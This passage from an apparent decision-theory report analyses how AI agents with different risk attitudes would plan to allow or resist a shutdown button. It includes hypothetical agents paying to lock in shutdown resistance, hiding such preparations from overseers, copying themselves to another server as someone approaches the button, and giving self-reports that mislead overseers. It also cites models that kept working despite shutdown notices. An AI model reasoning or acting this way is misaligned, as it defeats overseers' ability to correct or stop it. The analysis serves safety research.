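She would also give up as much as 9.9 utils to avoid learning that a press is coming, if not knowing meant that she would never resist. In the earlier example of false alarms, Rhoda wanted to block the shutdown requests themselves, and blocking them would have kept her running. Here she avoids only the advance warning, and the press goes through. Overseers who noticed an agent avoiding information about its button would need to find out whether that information was a shutdown request or only a warning that a press was coming.

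So far Rhoda has predicted her later choice with certainty. Neth argues that a sufficiently advanced agent should have some doubt about how it will respond to new evidence, because it is a physical system whose updating could go wrong. Suppose Rhoda gives herself an even chance of resisting after E. Her situation is then worth about 992.5 utils, so she would still give up about 7.5 utils for the lock, only a quarter less than when she was certain she would resist.

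Thornley would count any such loss of utility as a money pump, because Rhoda could have allowed the shutdown without it. He made the general point in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, which defends agents who violate Independence and had claimed that sophisticated agents are immune to money pumps. The essay's author accepted the correction. For the overseers, though, an agent that wastes a few utils on a lock is better than one that resists shutdown.

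### The risk-seeking mirror

The risk-seeking agent can change its mind in the other direction. An example is the same setup, except that resisting yields 3000 with probability 1/11 and nothing otherwise.

| | Beforehand | After E |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1000 | 1000 |
| Resist | 1148.7 | 904.5 |

Before E, resisting adds a 1% chance of 3000 to a day that will probably be ordinary, and the agent gives that chance a weight of 0.1. After E, the chance of success is about 9%, but the agent gives it a weight of only 0.3, so it prefers the certain 1000. In this case, Eulalie and Rhoda would both allow the shutdown before and after E.

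A naive risk-seeking agent plans to resist shutdown but then cooperates. A sophisticated one foresees that it will cooperate and would give up as much as 148.7 utils beforehand to commit itself to resisting. For example, it might set up a program that copies it to another server as soon as anyone approaches the button, without any further decision by the agent. A resolute one follows its plan to resist even though, by then, it would prefer to allow the shutdown.

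Foresight therefore makes Rhoda safer and the risk-seeking agent more dangerous. Rhoda can bind herself openly with her overseers' help, but the risk-seeking agent has to hide its preparations from them. It also keeps to its plan at much higher press probabilities than Rhoda does, since with these payoffs it plans to resist whenever the chance of E is below about 90%.

### The direction depends on the payoffs

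Both examples assume that an ordinary day is worth exactly as much as a shutdown, so they don't show that cautious agents in general plan to allow shutdown and bold ones plan to resist. If the designers don't compensate the agent, an uninterrupted day might well be better than any outcome possible once the overseers move. Suppose such a day is worth 3000.

| Agent | Day without a press | Resisting after E | Plan beforehand | Choice after E |
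|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhoda | 1000 | 2000 (10/11) or 0 | Allow (1000 against 990.1) | Resist (1652.9 against 1000) |
| Rhoda | 3000 | 1150 (10/11) or 0 | Resist (2592.5 against 2584.2) | Allow (1000 against 950.4) |
| Risk-seeking | 1000 | 3000 (1/11) or 0 | Resist (1148.7 against 1000) | Allow (1000 against 904.5) |
| Risk-seeking | 3000 | 2000 (4/11) or 0 | Allow (2886.8 against 2872.1) | Resist (1206.0 against 1000) |

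In the second row, sophisticated Rhoda would give up as many as 8.3 utils to make sure that she resists. When an ordinary day is the best outcome, she worries less beforehand about the worst results of resisting, because most of her weight on bad outcomes goes to E as a whole, however she responds. After E, only the gamble on resisting is left, and she treats it more cautiously. With r(p) = p², she becomes more cautious in this way whenever the ordinary day is at least as good as every possible result after E. In those cases, she may plan to resist and later give in, but she never plans to give in and later resists.

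One of her two kinds of reversal is easier to produce than the other. With an ordinary day worth 1,000, she changes her mind if successful resistance is worth between about 1,210 and 2,990. With an ordinary day worth 3,000, the range is only about 1,106 to 1,210. Outside these ranges, her later choice matches her plan.

### Asking the agent what it will do

Overseers might test an agent by asking what it plans to do when they come to press the button. Naive Rhoda, in the first example, would say she plans to allow it, and a naive risk-seeking agent in the mirror case would say it plans to resist. Both would answer sincerely, but each would then do the opposite of what it had planned. If the overseers kept the agent that gave the reassuring answer and scrapped the other, they would keep the one that resists.

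Sophisticated agents predict their own behavior correctly, but their answers can still mislead. Rhoda would admit that she will resist, which sounds alarming, but she would welcome a lock. The risk-seeking agent would truthfully say that it will allow the shutdown if nothing changes, while looking for a way to bind itself to resist. It would also pass a realistic drill if it had not yet had a chance to bind itself. Asking each agent what it would give up now to change its later choice would be more useful, and watching what it does when it has the opportunity would be better still.

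Current language models seem to be poor at predicting themselves for more ordinary reasons. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models said they would do with what they did. Other models' answers about *themselves* tracked a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, scoring 0.35 against 0.24. Training a model on records of its own behaviour could improve its predictions of that behaviour, but it also changed the behaviour. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that to answer accurately, a model would have to simulate the situation, have a good model of itself, and combine the two, and that its training gives little reason to expect this. Neither paper shows that the models have Rhoda's attitude to risk. But if a model did, its answers could mislead overseers both because of that attitude and because it predicts itself poorly.

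### What Backward Induction assumes

Thornley's First Theorem assumes sophisticated choice, through its Backward Induction condition and its assumption that agents never act against a strict preference. Naive Rhoda violates the first because she mispredicts her next choice, and resolute Rhoda violates the second because she chooses against her preference at the time.

Thornley doubts that an agent that violated Backward Induction could be useful, since it "wouldn't think even one timestep ahead". That is a good objection to an agent with no foresight, but resolute Rhoda thinks as far ahead as anyone, and naive Rhoda makes plans, even if she fails to carry them out. Thorstad mentions that some authors, such as the game theorist Ken Binmore, reject Backward Induction as a principle of choice over time.

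Thornley's other test is whether violating a condition would help to keep an agent shutdownable. Being resolute helps when Rhoda plans to allow the shutdown, and does harm when the risk-seeking agent plans to resist. Being naive has the opposite effects. Designers can't choose between these methods without knowing the agent's risk function, its payoffs, and how likely it thinks the button is to be pressed.

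### Would the agent make itself resolute?

An agent that can rewrite itself might not need a lock, because it could make itself resolute instead. Sophisticated Rhoda would give up as much to become resolute as she would for any other guarantee that she will allow the shutdown. The reference article *Updateless Decision Theory* says more generally that AI systems have an incentive to modify themselves when they want to commit early to a different choice from the one they would otherwise make later. It adds that such self-modification is inherently risky.

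In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define an agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self. Before E, sophisticated Rhoda doesn't trust the Rhoda who will see the overseers coming. They prove that an agent which chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that only its outward behaviour affects its results. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is another that produces the same behaviour without it, and the agent values the two equally. They state the theorem for expected utility maximisers, but this step doesn't depend on how the agent values a policy, so once Rhoda is resolute, she too has no reason to modify herself further.

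A sophisticated agent might still not rewrite its own utility function. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) discusses an artificial general intelligence whose preferences change because of how it discounts the future. On Monday, for example, it prefers 30 on Wednesday to 16 on Tuesday, but on Tuesday it takes the 16. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that its creators may have blocked changes to its utility function, or that it may dislike being changed. It may also find it easier to restrict its later self, for instance by reducing that self's intelligence or corrupting its information. More worryingly, it might delay the change until it is free of human control, to hide that it can rewrite itself. This last reason would matter most to the risk-seeking agent, whose overseers would object to the plan it wants to lock in.

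If the agent goes ahead, it locks in the plan it prefers at the time. In Miller and Yampolskiy's version, the altered agent discounts the future as its past self would have wanted at the moment of alteration. Rhoda would do the equivalent by continuing to judge her choices by the probabilities she had when she rewrote herself. If she rewrites herself when she thinks the button has an 11% chance of being pressed, she will allow the shutdown. If she puts the chance at 30% when she does it, she values resisting at 1020.6 and locks in that plan instead. After E, she would use the same ability to make sure nothing stopped her from resisting.

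Buchak notes that a resolute plan could be a compromise between the agent's time-slices instead of following its earliest preferences. It is hard to see what the compromise would be here, since Rhoda either resists or doesn't. She could toss a coin after E, but she dislikes mixtures. Before E, she values the toss at 992.5, which is closer to the value of resisting (990.1) than of allowing (1000). After E, she values it at about 1118, which is much closer to the value of allowing (1000) than of resisting (1652.9).

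These plans are all the agent's own, and it may defend its plan against its overseers. Demski and colleagues describe corrigibility as a form of trust in humans, in which an AI system does not want to interfere when people modify it. A risk-seeking agent that has locked in its resistance would give up as much as 148.7 utils to stop its overseers from removing the lock. Once they move to press the button, it would give up as much as 95.5 utils to have the lock removed, but by then it may no longer control the lock.

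## How unrelated risks change what the agent does with the button

Eulalie can work through a large decision one piece at a time, replacing each piece with its calculated value. Briggs's second criticism of REU theory is that Rhoda can't do this, because the value she gives to part of a gamble depends on what the rest of the gamble contains. Briggs concludes that Rhoda will find decisions much harder to make, not that she is irrational. For the same reason, Rhoda's response to a shutdown button can depend on risks that have nothing to do with the button. The button cases and figures below are again calculations from Buchak's formula unless a source is named.

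### One button, three kinds of day

Suppose again that there is an 11% chance that the overseers will move to press the button (event E). If they do, allowing the shutdown yields 1000 utils, and resisting yields 2000 with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. Rhoda fixes her plan in advance and keeps to it. The only thing that varies is her payoff if E does not occur.

| Day without a press | Plan to allow | Plan to resist | Sure amount equivalent to resisting | Rhoda's plan |
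|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.1 | 20 | 1652.9 | Resist |
| 1000 | 1000 | 990.1 | 952.4 | Allow |
| 3000 | 2584.2 | 2752.3 | 1808.6 | Resist |

The fourth column gives the guaranteed amount that could replace the gamble on resisting without changing the value of Rhoda's plan. For Eulalie, it is 1818.2 in every row. For Rhoda, it falls below the 1000 she gets for allowing the shutdown in the second row only, although the button, the odds and the payoffs after E are the same throughout. (Briggs makes the point with the Allais lotteries and prints the two values as 991.1 and 979, which do not follow from the formula; with Briggs's extra util they should be 1653.9 and 953.4, and the wider gap strengthens the conclusion.)

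The difference arises because Rhoda gives an outcome less weight the higher it ranks. If an ordinary day is worth 3000, successful resistance is one of the worse outcomes and gets a weight of 0.188. Its weight falls to only 0.01 if an ordinary day is worth 1000, because it is then the best outcome. Failed resistance has a weight of about 0.02 in both cases.

With these payoffs, Rhoda plans to allow the shutdown only if an ordinary day is worth between about 444 and 1056 utils. A designer who made ordinary days slightly more rewarding could lead her to plan to resist shutdown, without changing anything related to the button.

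### When the button can be considered alone

Buchak replies that only a weaker version of Briggs's claim is true. Rhoda can treat part of a gamble separately if no outcome from the rest of the gamble ranks between that part's worst and best outcomes.

Briggs's example is a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping, which may contain a dubious additive. The cursed outcomes have utilities from −50 to −30, and the others from 10 to 30. Rhoda can consider the cursed outcomes on their own, since they all rank below the rest, but she can't do the same with the outcomes that include a topping, because they are spread through the ranking. Buchak suggests that this may just show that Rhoda is "appropriately discriminating", since the curse is what a buyer ought to be thinking about.

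By the same reasoning, Rhoda can consider the button alone if every pressed outcome ranks below every unpressed one, as in the third row of the table. Changing the ordinary day from 3000 to 30,000, or to a gamble between 2500 and 5000, leaves the value of resisting at 1808.6. The value is also stable, at 1652.9, if every pressed outcome ranks above every unpressed one. But it can change if an unpressed outcome ranks among the pressed ones, as in the second row.

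Buchak adds that the probability of each group of outcomes must stay fixed. This limits how much the reply helps with a shutdown button, because tampering changes the probability of a press. In the third row, resisting is worth 1808.6 if the chance of E is 11%, but 1763.1 if it is 50%. The agent can decide separately what to do when the overseers come, but it can't decide separately how likely it wants that to be.

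Designers may also break the condition themselves by using utility indifference. If the unpressed outcomes vary in utility, this method places the pressed outcome between the best and worst of them, so the ranking no longer separates pressed from unpressed outcomes.

### Testing an agent in isolation

Suppose developers test Rhoda in a staged episode where she gets nothing unless the overseers come. She plans to resist shutdown. In a job where an ordinary day was worth 1000, she would have planned to allow it, so the test raises a false alarm.

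The opposite mistake, passing an agent who will later resist shutdown, is more dangerous. She allows the shutdown in a staged episode where an ordinary day is worth 1000 but resists in a job where it is worth 3000, even though her risk function has not changed and she has not tried to deceive anyone. To predict her behaviour, the test would have to reproduce what she stands to get when nobody presses the button, as well as what happens when somebody does.

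These failures affect an agent that keeps to a plan made before E. An agent that chooses again after E no longer has any chance of an ordinary day, so it values resisting at 1652.9 in all three cases. Outcomes that have become impossible don't distort a test of this second agent, but other gambles whose results the agent doesn't yet know still can.

### Gambles that are still pending

With the faulty scanner and 30 pages stored, Rhoda prefers that the button be pressed, since she values the coin flip between 0 and 100 pages at only 25. Now suppose a second scanner in another building is scanning a separate batch with the same odds, and the button doesn't affect it.

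If someone presses the button, she has 30 pages plus the pending flip, which is worth 55. If nobody does, she has two independent flips. Her total is then at least 100 with probability 0.75 and 200 with probability 0.25, which is worth

0.75² × 100 + 0.25² × 100 = 62.5.

She now prefers to carry on. The second scanner raises the value of the first flip from 25 pages to 37.5, because she still gets pages if one machine gives a bad result and the other works. With 99 other flips pending, one more is worth about 48.6 pages to her.

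The risk-seeking agent's preference shifts in the other direction. With 60 pages stored, it prefers to carry on when no other flips are pending, but prefers a press when four are. The other flips bring both agents' preferences closer to those of Eulalie, who prefers a press whenever more than 50 pages are stored, whatever else is going on.

Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, use this kind of background risk to quantify their objection that money is itself a gamble. They add a bell-shaped spread to each Allais prize, with a standard deviation equal to a fifth of the utility gained from the million. An agent with Rhoda's risk function then values the "safe" option at 0.887 and the gamble at 0.900, so it takes the gamble, as Eulalie would.

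Their calculation also applies to the button, because the second row of the table has the same structure as their first Allais choice. If unrelated events add a spread of 200 utils to every outcome, allowing the shutdown is worth 887 utils to Rhoda and planning to resist is worth 900. A spread of only about 89 utils is enough to change her plan. If being shut down also shielded her from the unrelated events, it would take a spread of about 137 utils to change it.

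Buchak has two answers to Thoma and Weisberg. One is that their bell curves have the wrong shape. A million dollars mainly makes the worst lives less likely, so its outcomes should cluster near the top with a long tail below, and the reverse should hold for winning nothing. With curves like these, and a smaller utility difference between the two prizes, an agent with Rhoda's risk function can make the Allais choices even with a spread of up to 0.17. Buchak admits this is speculative, since nobody knows how most people who make those choices think about the money.

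The other answer is that people should take the outcomes in a thought experiment at face value. Someone told to compare a sure million with a gamble should not consider lawsuits and illness. This seems a good defence of the reasoning behind the Allais choices, but it doesn't help predict what an agent will do with its button, because the agent faces other risks whether or not the designers include them in their description of the problem.

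No real agent could list all its risks, either. Thoma and Weisberg argue that an REU maximiser with limited time should therefore apply *expected utility* to small, simplified problems. Grouping outcomes doesn't change expected utility, and the expected utility will usually be close to the REU of the full problem. Grouping can change REU a good deal, however. In their example, a lottery with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 is worth 5/9 to an agent with Rhoda's risk function, but only 4/9 if the agent first replaces the two lower outcomes with their own REU of 1/4.

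### Weighing many days together

The same effect occurs when an agent considers a series of its own choices as one large gamble. With r(p) = p², a lottery's REU is the average result of playing it twice and keeping the worse result, because if one play has probability p of reaching a given level, both plays reach it with probability p². If a coin flip pays 100 or 0, the worse of two flips is often 0, but the worse of two averages, each taken over a hundred flips, is usually not far below 50.

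The table applies r to the average of n independent flips between 0 and 100.

| Number of flips | Rhoda | Eulalie | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 70.7 |
| 2 | 31.25 | 50 | 68.3 |
| 4 | 36.3 | 50 | 65.2 |
| 10 | 41.2 | 50 | 60.6 |
| 100 | 47.2 | 50 | 53.5 |

For large n, Rhoda's value is about 50 − 28/√n, which approaches 50 as n grows. Other continuous risk functions give the same limit because, by the law of large numbers, the average is almost certain to be close to 50. The weight on reaching any level below 50 therefore approaches r(1) = 1, and the weight on reaching any level above 50 approaches r(0) = 0.

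Suppose the faulty scanner stays in use, and each morning the agent can either have its button pressed, with 30 pages stored, or carry on and take the coin flip. If Rhoda considers one day alone, she wants a press. If she considers two days together, she prefers to carry on both times, because that is worth 62.5 pages to her and two presses are worth 60. With 45 pages stored each day instead of 30, she wants a press every day if she is planning for up to 31 days, and no presses if she is planning for longer.

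Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that REU theory therefore fails to offer a real alternative to expected utility theory. The argument starts from the economist Paul Samuelson's story of a colleague who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but said he would accept a hundred such bets. An agent with Rhoda's risk function who values every dollar equally would make the same choices, because it values one bet at −$25 and a hundred at more than $4,000. REU theory thus seems to account for the colleague's preferences, but Thoma points out that people face small gambles throughout their lives. Someone who would accept a hundred bets together, and who will be offered similar ones over the years, seems to have no good reason to refuse the first.

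The argument assumes that the agent is resolute, since a sophisticated agent that knew it would be offered exactly a hundred bets would refuse each one. It also assumes that an agent should try to choose as it would if it took its whole life into account. On these assumptions, Rhoda treats small gambles almost as Eulalie does.

Giving up the second assumption leads to a different problem. Thoma imagines a commuter choosing between a bicycle, which always takes the same time, and an unreliable train. The utilities are the same as in Samuelson's bet. A commuter with Rhoda's risk function cycles if she plans two days at a time but takes the train if she plans three days at a time. If any planning horizon is acceptable, r no longer describes a stable attitude to risk and gives little guidance about what to do.

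Buchak can't easily answer that agents should consider each gamble alone, because her reply to another critic, James Joyce, depends on agents looking ahead. In Joyce's example, one bookie offers to sell an agent with Rhoda's risk function a bet for 10 cents, and a second offers to buy the same bet for 50 cents. The bet pays $1 with probability 0.3. An agent who considered the offers separately would find each slightly bad, turn both down and miss a guaranteed 40 cents. Buchak says that the agent should accept both, because the price of a bet depends on the other bets the agent has and can expect to face.

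For an artificial agent, the horizon might be part of the design rather than a matter of perspective. Tomorrow's gambles can affect the archive agent's caution today if it cares about its total over several years, but not if it cares only about today's pages. Designers who knew r but not the period the utility function covers could not tell whether the agent would want its button pressed.

### Where caution survives

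Wilkinson replies in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that Thoma's conclusion is too strong. Wilkinson proves that if one option has a strictly higher expected value than another, an agent with any continuous risk function will prefer the first once it faces enough further gambles, even if they are all different. But this may take more gambles than any agent will face.

One of Wilkinson's examples is a choice between curing one person of blindness for certain and taking a 1% chance of curing 101 people. Wilkinson says that an agent with Rhoda's risk function prefers the gamble once the choice is repeated 11 times, but Buchak's formula gives about 320,000 repetitions, which strengthens the case against Thoma. More cautious agents need even more repetitions. For any fixed number of further gambles, the agent also remains cautious about some choice with high enough stakes.

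The theorem also doesn't apply when two options have equal expected value, as they do under utility indifference. If the designers credit the archive agent with 50 pages whenever someone presses the button, Rhoda prefers a press to the coin flip however many days she considers together, so a long horizon doesn't make the correction work for her. She would give up 25 pages to have the button pressed on a single day. Over a hundred days, that falls to about 2.8 pages a day, but the total rises to about 282 pages.

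Sophisticated agents are another exception. Wilkinson notes that such an agent must judge its last decision with no later gambles to soften the risk, so it may become cautious again near the end. An archive agent that knew its contract was about to end might start to want the button pressed, even though it would have avoided this a month earlier.

Thoma's argument concerns small, largely independent gambles, but a shutdown may be large or affect what happens afterwards. Suppose the scanner works perfectly and the agent loses 100 pages for each day it is shut down. If each day has a separate 10% chance of a press that affects only that day, Rhoda would give up 19 pages to rule out a press on a single day. Planning for a hundred days together, she would give up about 11.7 pages a day to rule them all out, not much more than Eulalie's 10. If instead there is one 10% chance, on the first morning,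 of a press that shuts the agent down for all hundred days, the daily results all depend on that one press, so they don't average out. Rhoda would then give up 19 pages a day to prevent it, or 1,900 in all, while Eulalie would give up 1,000.

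## Whether trained AI systems weight risk in this way

This report has so far assumed that the agent has a risk function and acts on it. Neth makes a similar assumption about decision rules in general, but concedes that a reader might doubt it, because nothing in existing approaches to AI, such as the transformer architecture behind current language models, "obviously corresponds to such decision rules". A system could still come to behave like Rhoda if its designers built r into its training objective, or if it picked up a similar attitude from its training data. Engineers already do the first in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, but the evidence for the second is much weaker.

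### Writing r into a training objective

Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average total reward. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes two ways to make it sensitive to risk. Designers can apply a curved utility function to the reward and average the results, or they can leave the rewards unchanged and reweight the probabilities. The second method uses a distortion risk measure, which is Buchak's idea in different notation.

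The definition in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) uses a function h that distorts cumulative probabilities. Number the possible totals from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, and let F(xᵢ) be the probability of getting xᵢ or less, with F(x₀) = 0. The system then maximises the sum, over all i, of

xᵢ × [h(F(xᵢ)) − h(F(xᵢ₋₁))].

Here h applies to the probability of a given outcome or worse, while r applies to the probability of that outcome or better. The two formulas agree if r(p) = 1 − h(1 − p). For Rhoda, h(t) = 2t − t². In the first version of the archive example, the scanner gave 60 pages with probability 0.2 and 110 otherwise. Since h(0.2) = 0.36, the objective is 0.36 × 60 + 0.64 × 110 = 92, the same value as Rhoda's earlier. For conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) over the worst tenth of cases, h rises in a straight line to 1 at t = 0.1 and stays there.

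*Policy Gradient Methods for Distortion Risk Measures* (2021) gives algorithms for training a system to optimize a distortion risk measure, and notes that engineers can choose whichever distortion function h suits their problem. Other work, such as *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), uses cumulative prospect theory. If every possible result counts as a gain, that theory's weighting function for gains plays the same role as the risk function r in risk-weighted expected utility.

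Rank-weighted training has also been used on language models. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single model on CVaR objectives and let users choose how risk-averse it should be each time they run it. Their aim is to prevent rare but severely harmful outputs. The objective determines which behaviour training reinforces, but the trained model need not contain a copy of it. The model therefore may not give extra weight to bad outcomes when it chooses between gambles or decides what to do about a shutdown button.

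### Why step-by-step planning is difficult

Many reinforcement learning algorithms work backwards, valuing a situation by adding the immediate reward to the value of the situation that follows and averaging over what might happen next. This works because an average of averages is the overall average, a property that REU lacks.

When Rhoda considered two days with the faulty scanner together, she preferred two coin flips, which she valued at 62.5 pages, to two presses. Her best plan, however, depends on the first result. She flips on the first day, then chooses a press, which gives her 30 pages, if she got 100 pages, or another flip if she got none. This plan gives her 0 pages with probability 1/4, 100 with probability 1/4 and 130 with probability 1/2, and she values it at 63.75 pages.

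An algorithm that looks for this plan has to keep track of the first day's pages, even though they don't affect how the scanner works on the second. Rhoda would also abandon the plan if she could reconsider after a bad first day. The plan calls for her to flip again, but by then she values the flip at 25 and a press at 30. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures* (2024) says that risk measures applied once to a whole run often lead to "precommitment" strategies for this reason. The trained system would have to stick to its original plan, as resolute Rhoda does.

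Engineers can avoid the conflict by applying the risk measure again at each step. Such methods aim for time consistency. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures* (2023) explains this as the requirement that if one course of action will look at least as good as another from some future time, it should not look worse now. A step-by-step version of Rhoda has the button pressed on both days. Two systems with the same r can therefore have different preferences about the button because their designers chose different algorithms.

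*Beyond CVaR* (2025) cites a theorem about a broad class of risk measures that depend only on outcomes and their probabilities. Within that class, only the "entropic" measure, with the plain average as a limiting case, gives the same answer when applied step by step as when applied to the whole run. The entropic measure of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that an expected utility maximiser with an exponential utility function would value as much as the gamble. So the risk-averse agent that plans most easily has a curved utility function and no separate risk-weighting function r.

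### What studies of language models measure

The largest recent study is *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, by Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026). They gave 54 models personality-style surveys, choices between lotteries and sure payments, and real people's dilemmas, such as whether to change careers. They kept the 29 models that answered competently and consistently enough, and found them slightly more risk-averse than 547 human participants. When the prize was $10, models often treated the lottery as a maths problem and maximised expected value. Models differed from one another only when the stakes were about $1,000 or more.

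These lotteries can't distinguish r from curved utility. Each offers a chance p of a prize Y and otherwise nothing. Rhoda, if she values every dollar equally, would trade this for a sure p² × Y. So would an expected utility maximiser whose utility is the square root of money, because p × √Y is the square root of p² × Y. The two give the same answer to every question of this form.

A lottery with a guaranteed minimum can distinguish the two agents. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) uses one that pays $200 with probability 0.3 and $100 otherwise. Rhoda would value it at $109 and the other agent at about $126. The study fits a value function and a probability-weighting function to the models' answers, so in principle it can distinguish the two attitudes. However, its prompt includes the expected value of $130, which could lead the model to use that figure.

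Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios by answering with a single letter, without reasoning first. All twelve were risk-averse. But the question gave only each portfolio's average return and standard deviation, and the analysis assumed a quadratic utility function, so any rank-weighting by the models would have appeared as greater curvature in their estimated utility functions.

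Other studies allow for probability weighting. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), prospect theory models best fit the choices of eight of nine language models, though choices largely tracked expected value. Prospect theory combines a curved value function with weighted probabilities, so a good fit doesn't show that the weighting is responsible. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests language models against four axioms that together imply expected utility theory, including Independence. Rhoda would violate only Independence, but so would agents that follow some other theories, so a language model that violates only Independence need not share her attitude to risk. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), neither expected utility theory nor cumulative prospect theory, with one fixed set of parameters, captured Gemma-2-9B's choices among three-outcome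 gambles.

Giving models the Allais lotteries also would not establish whether they weight risk in this way. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that the Allais pattern conflicts with expected utility theory but does not show which of the theory's assumptions has failed. On one reading, the chooser has no complete ranking of the options, and so cannot be maximizing risk-weighted expected utility either.

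*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) states that it has not separated risk attitudes from utility curves and that tests at intermediate probabilities may miss non-linear weighting. It recommends studying very small chances of extreme results. This matters for a button that people rarely press, because Rhoda's incentive to remove a small chance of shutdown depends on how steep r is close to 1, which a question about a coin flip doesn't measure.

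### How stable the estimates are

Researchers disagree about whether models' risk preferences are stable, partly because they test different things. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) describe the preferences of 50 models as diverse but stable. They found that training models to be harmless, helpful and honest makes them more cautious, and that a 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduces its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. In Fish and colleagues' data, more capable models gave more coherent answers.

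A model that is cautious in one kind of test may take risks in another. Fish and colleagues found that survey scores predicted how risky a model's advice was across three wordings of the prompt, but lottery scores did not. Most of Anthropic's models were relatively willing to take risks in the surveys and relatively cautious in the large lotteries. If r describes only how a model answers lottery questions, it may be of little use for predicting what the model would do with a shutdown button in the middle of a task.

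Irrelevant details also affect models' choices. Buchanan and Foster found that all the models avoided portfolios that were plainly worse, and most ranked portfolios consistently. But when the two options were identical, many models chose almost entirely by position. Adding a plainly inferior third option also changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two. These effects can alter a choice only when a model is close to indifferent, which is the state utility indifference is designed to produce in an agent with a shutdown button.

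### Training models to be risk-averse

One reason to train a model to be cautious is that its users are cautious. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck et al., 2024) notes that most people are risk-averse in most circumstances, which suggests at first sight that agents acting for them should be too. The paper does not treat this as settled, because the answer depends on what alignment requires, why risk attitudes matter to people, how the agent is related to its user, and how such agents work.

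Forethought gives a different reason in its proposal for risk-averse AI, which is to make a misaligned system cheap to pay for good behaviour. The proposal relies on curved utility and rejects risk-weighting. Its example is an AI whose utility from w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe, and that there is a 51% chance people will keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. An offer of about $394 is enough to get it to cooperate, because its utility can never exceed 1 and $394 brings it to about 0.98.

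Risk-weighting wouldn't have this effect. If Rhoda valued every unit of resources equally, she would compare 0.5² times the universe with 0.51² times the payment, so she would demand about 96% of the universe. Eulalie would demand 98%. Even if Rhoda were certain to receive the payment, she would demand a quarter of the universe.

Forethought adds that a CARA agent makes the same choices whatever unrelated gambles it faces. Trainers can therefore reward the right choice without knowing how much the agent already has or expects to receive. They couldn't do this for Rhoda, whose choices depend on her other risks. The agent could still have a different attitude to risk when handling its user's money, much as a hedge fund pays cautious traders in a way that encourages them to take risks with the fund's money.

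Early experiments suggest that such training partly works. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to choose cautiously at low stakes. When they tested it at astronomically high stakes, the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly. Thornley is a co-author of both that study and Forethought's paper.

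He also worked on a follow-up, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), which describes the desired character in a written "constitution" and trains four models to behave as if they could always read it. On questions in unfamiliar formats, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on examples. One Gemma model became too cautious and turned down every gamble that was only slightly favourable. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards.

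One of the test questions shows how different this target is from Rhoda. The model has $70,000 and must choose between two gambles:

- an 86% chance of gaining $28,000, and otherwise losing everything;
- a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and otherwise losing everything.

The intended answer is the first, because a CARA agent cares almost entirely about the chance of ending with nothing. Rhoda, who values every dollar equally, would choose the second, which is worth about $584,000 to her, compared with $72,000 for the first, so the test would class her as risk-neutral. A high score doesn't prove that a model has a CARA utility function either, since a model that simply chose the more likely gain would also get this question right.

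### What curved utility changes at the button

The difference between the two kinds of caution affects how designers can compensate an agent for being shut down. Suppose the archive agent has Forethought's CARA utility function, with pages in place of dollars. It values a coin flip between 0 and 100 pages at about 38 pages. If a press leaves it with 38 pages, it has no reason to change the probability of a press. Rhoda is indifferent between the press and the coin flip at 25 pages, but she would still give up pages to settle whether the button is pressed. A second scanner running elsewhere would upset Rhoda's indifference but not the CARA agent's.

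Curved utility can still increase the incentive to tamper. Suppose an agent ends up with $400 if it is shut down and $1,000 if it carries on. If Eulalie and Rhoda both value every dollar equally, Eulalie would pay up to $60 to rule out a 10% chance of shutdown, and Rhoda up to $114. The CARA agent would pay up to about $372. Designers who train an agent to be risk-averse in Forethought's sense would therefore still need to make shutdown about as good for it as carrying on. But with such an agent, a single payment could achieve this even when the results of carrying on are uncertain.

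### A test that would measure r

Thorstad reviews experiments in which some models kept working despite shutdown notices, but these results do not measure r. A test of r would have to keep the outcomes fixed, vary the probability that someone presses the button, and record how much the agent gives up for control of the button.

Suppose a press leaves the agent with nothing, an afternoon without a press gives it exactly 100 pages, and it can pay to rule out a press completely. If it values every page equally, Buchak's formula predicts these maximum payments, in pages:

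| Press probability | Rhoda | Eulalie | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 0.25 | 43.8 | 25 | 13.4 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 50 | 29.3 |
| 0.75 | 93.8 | 75 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 90 | 68.4 |

Eulalie's payments lie on a straight line, and the others' lie on curves. A curve alone would not prove that an agent has a non-linear r, because an expected utility maximiser whose utility is the square root of the number of pages would make exactly Rhoda's payments.

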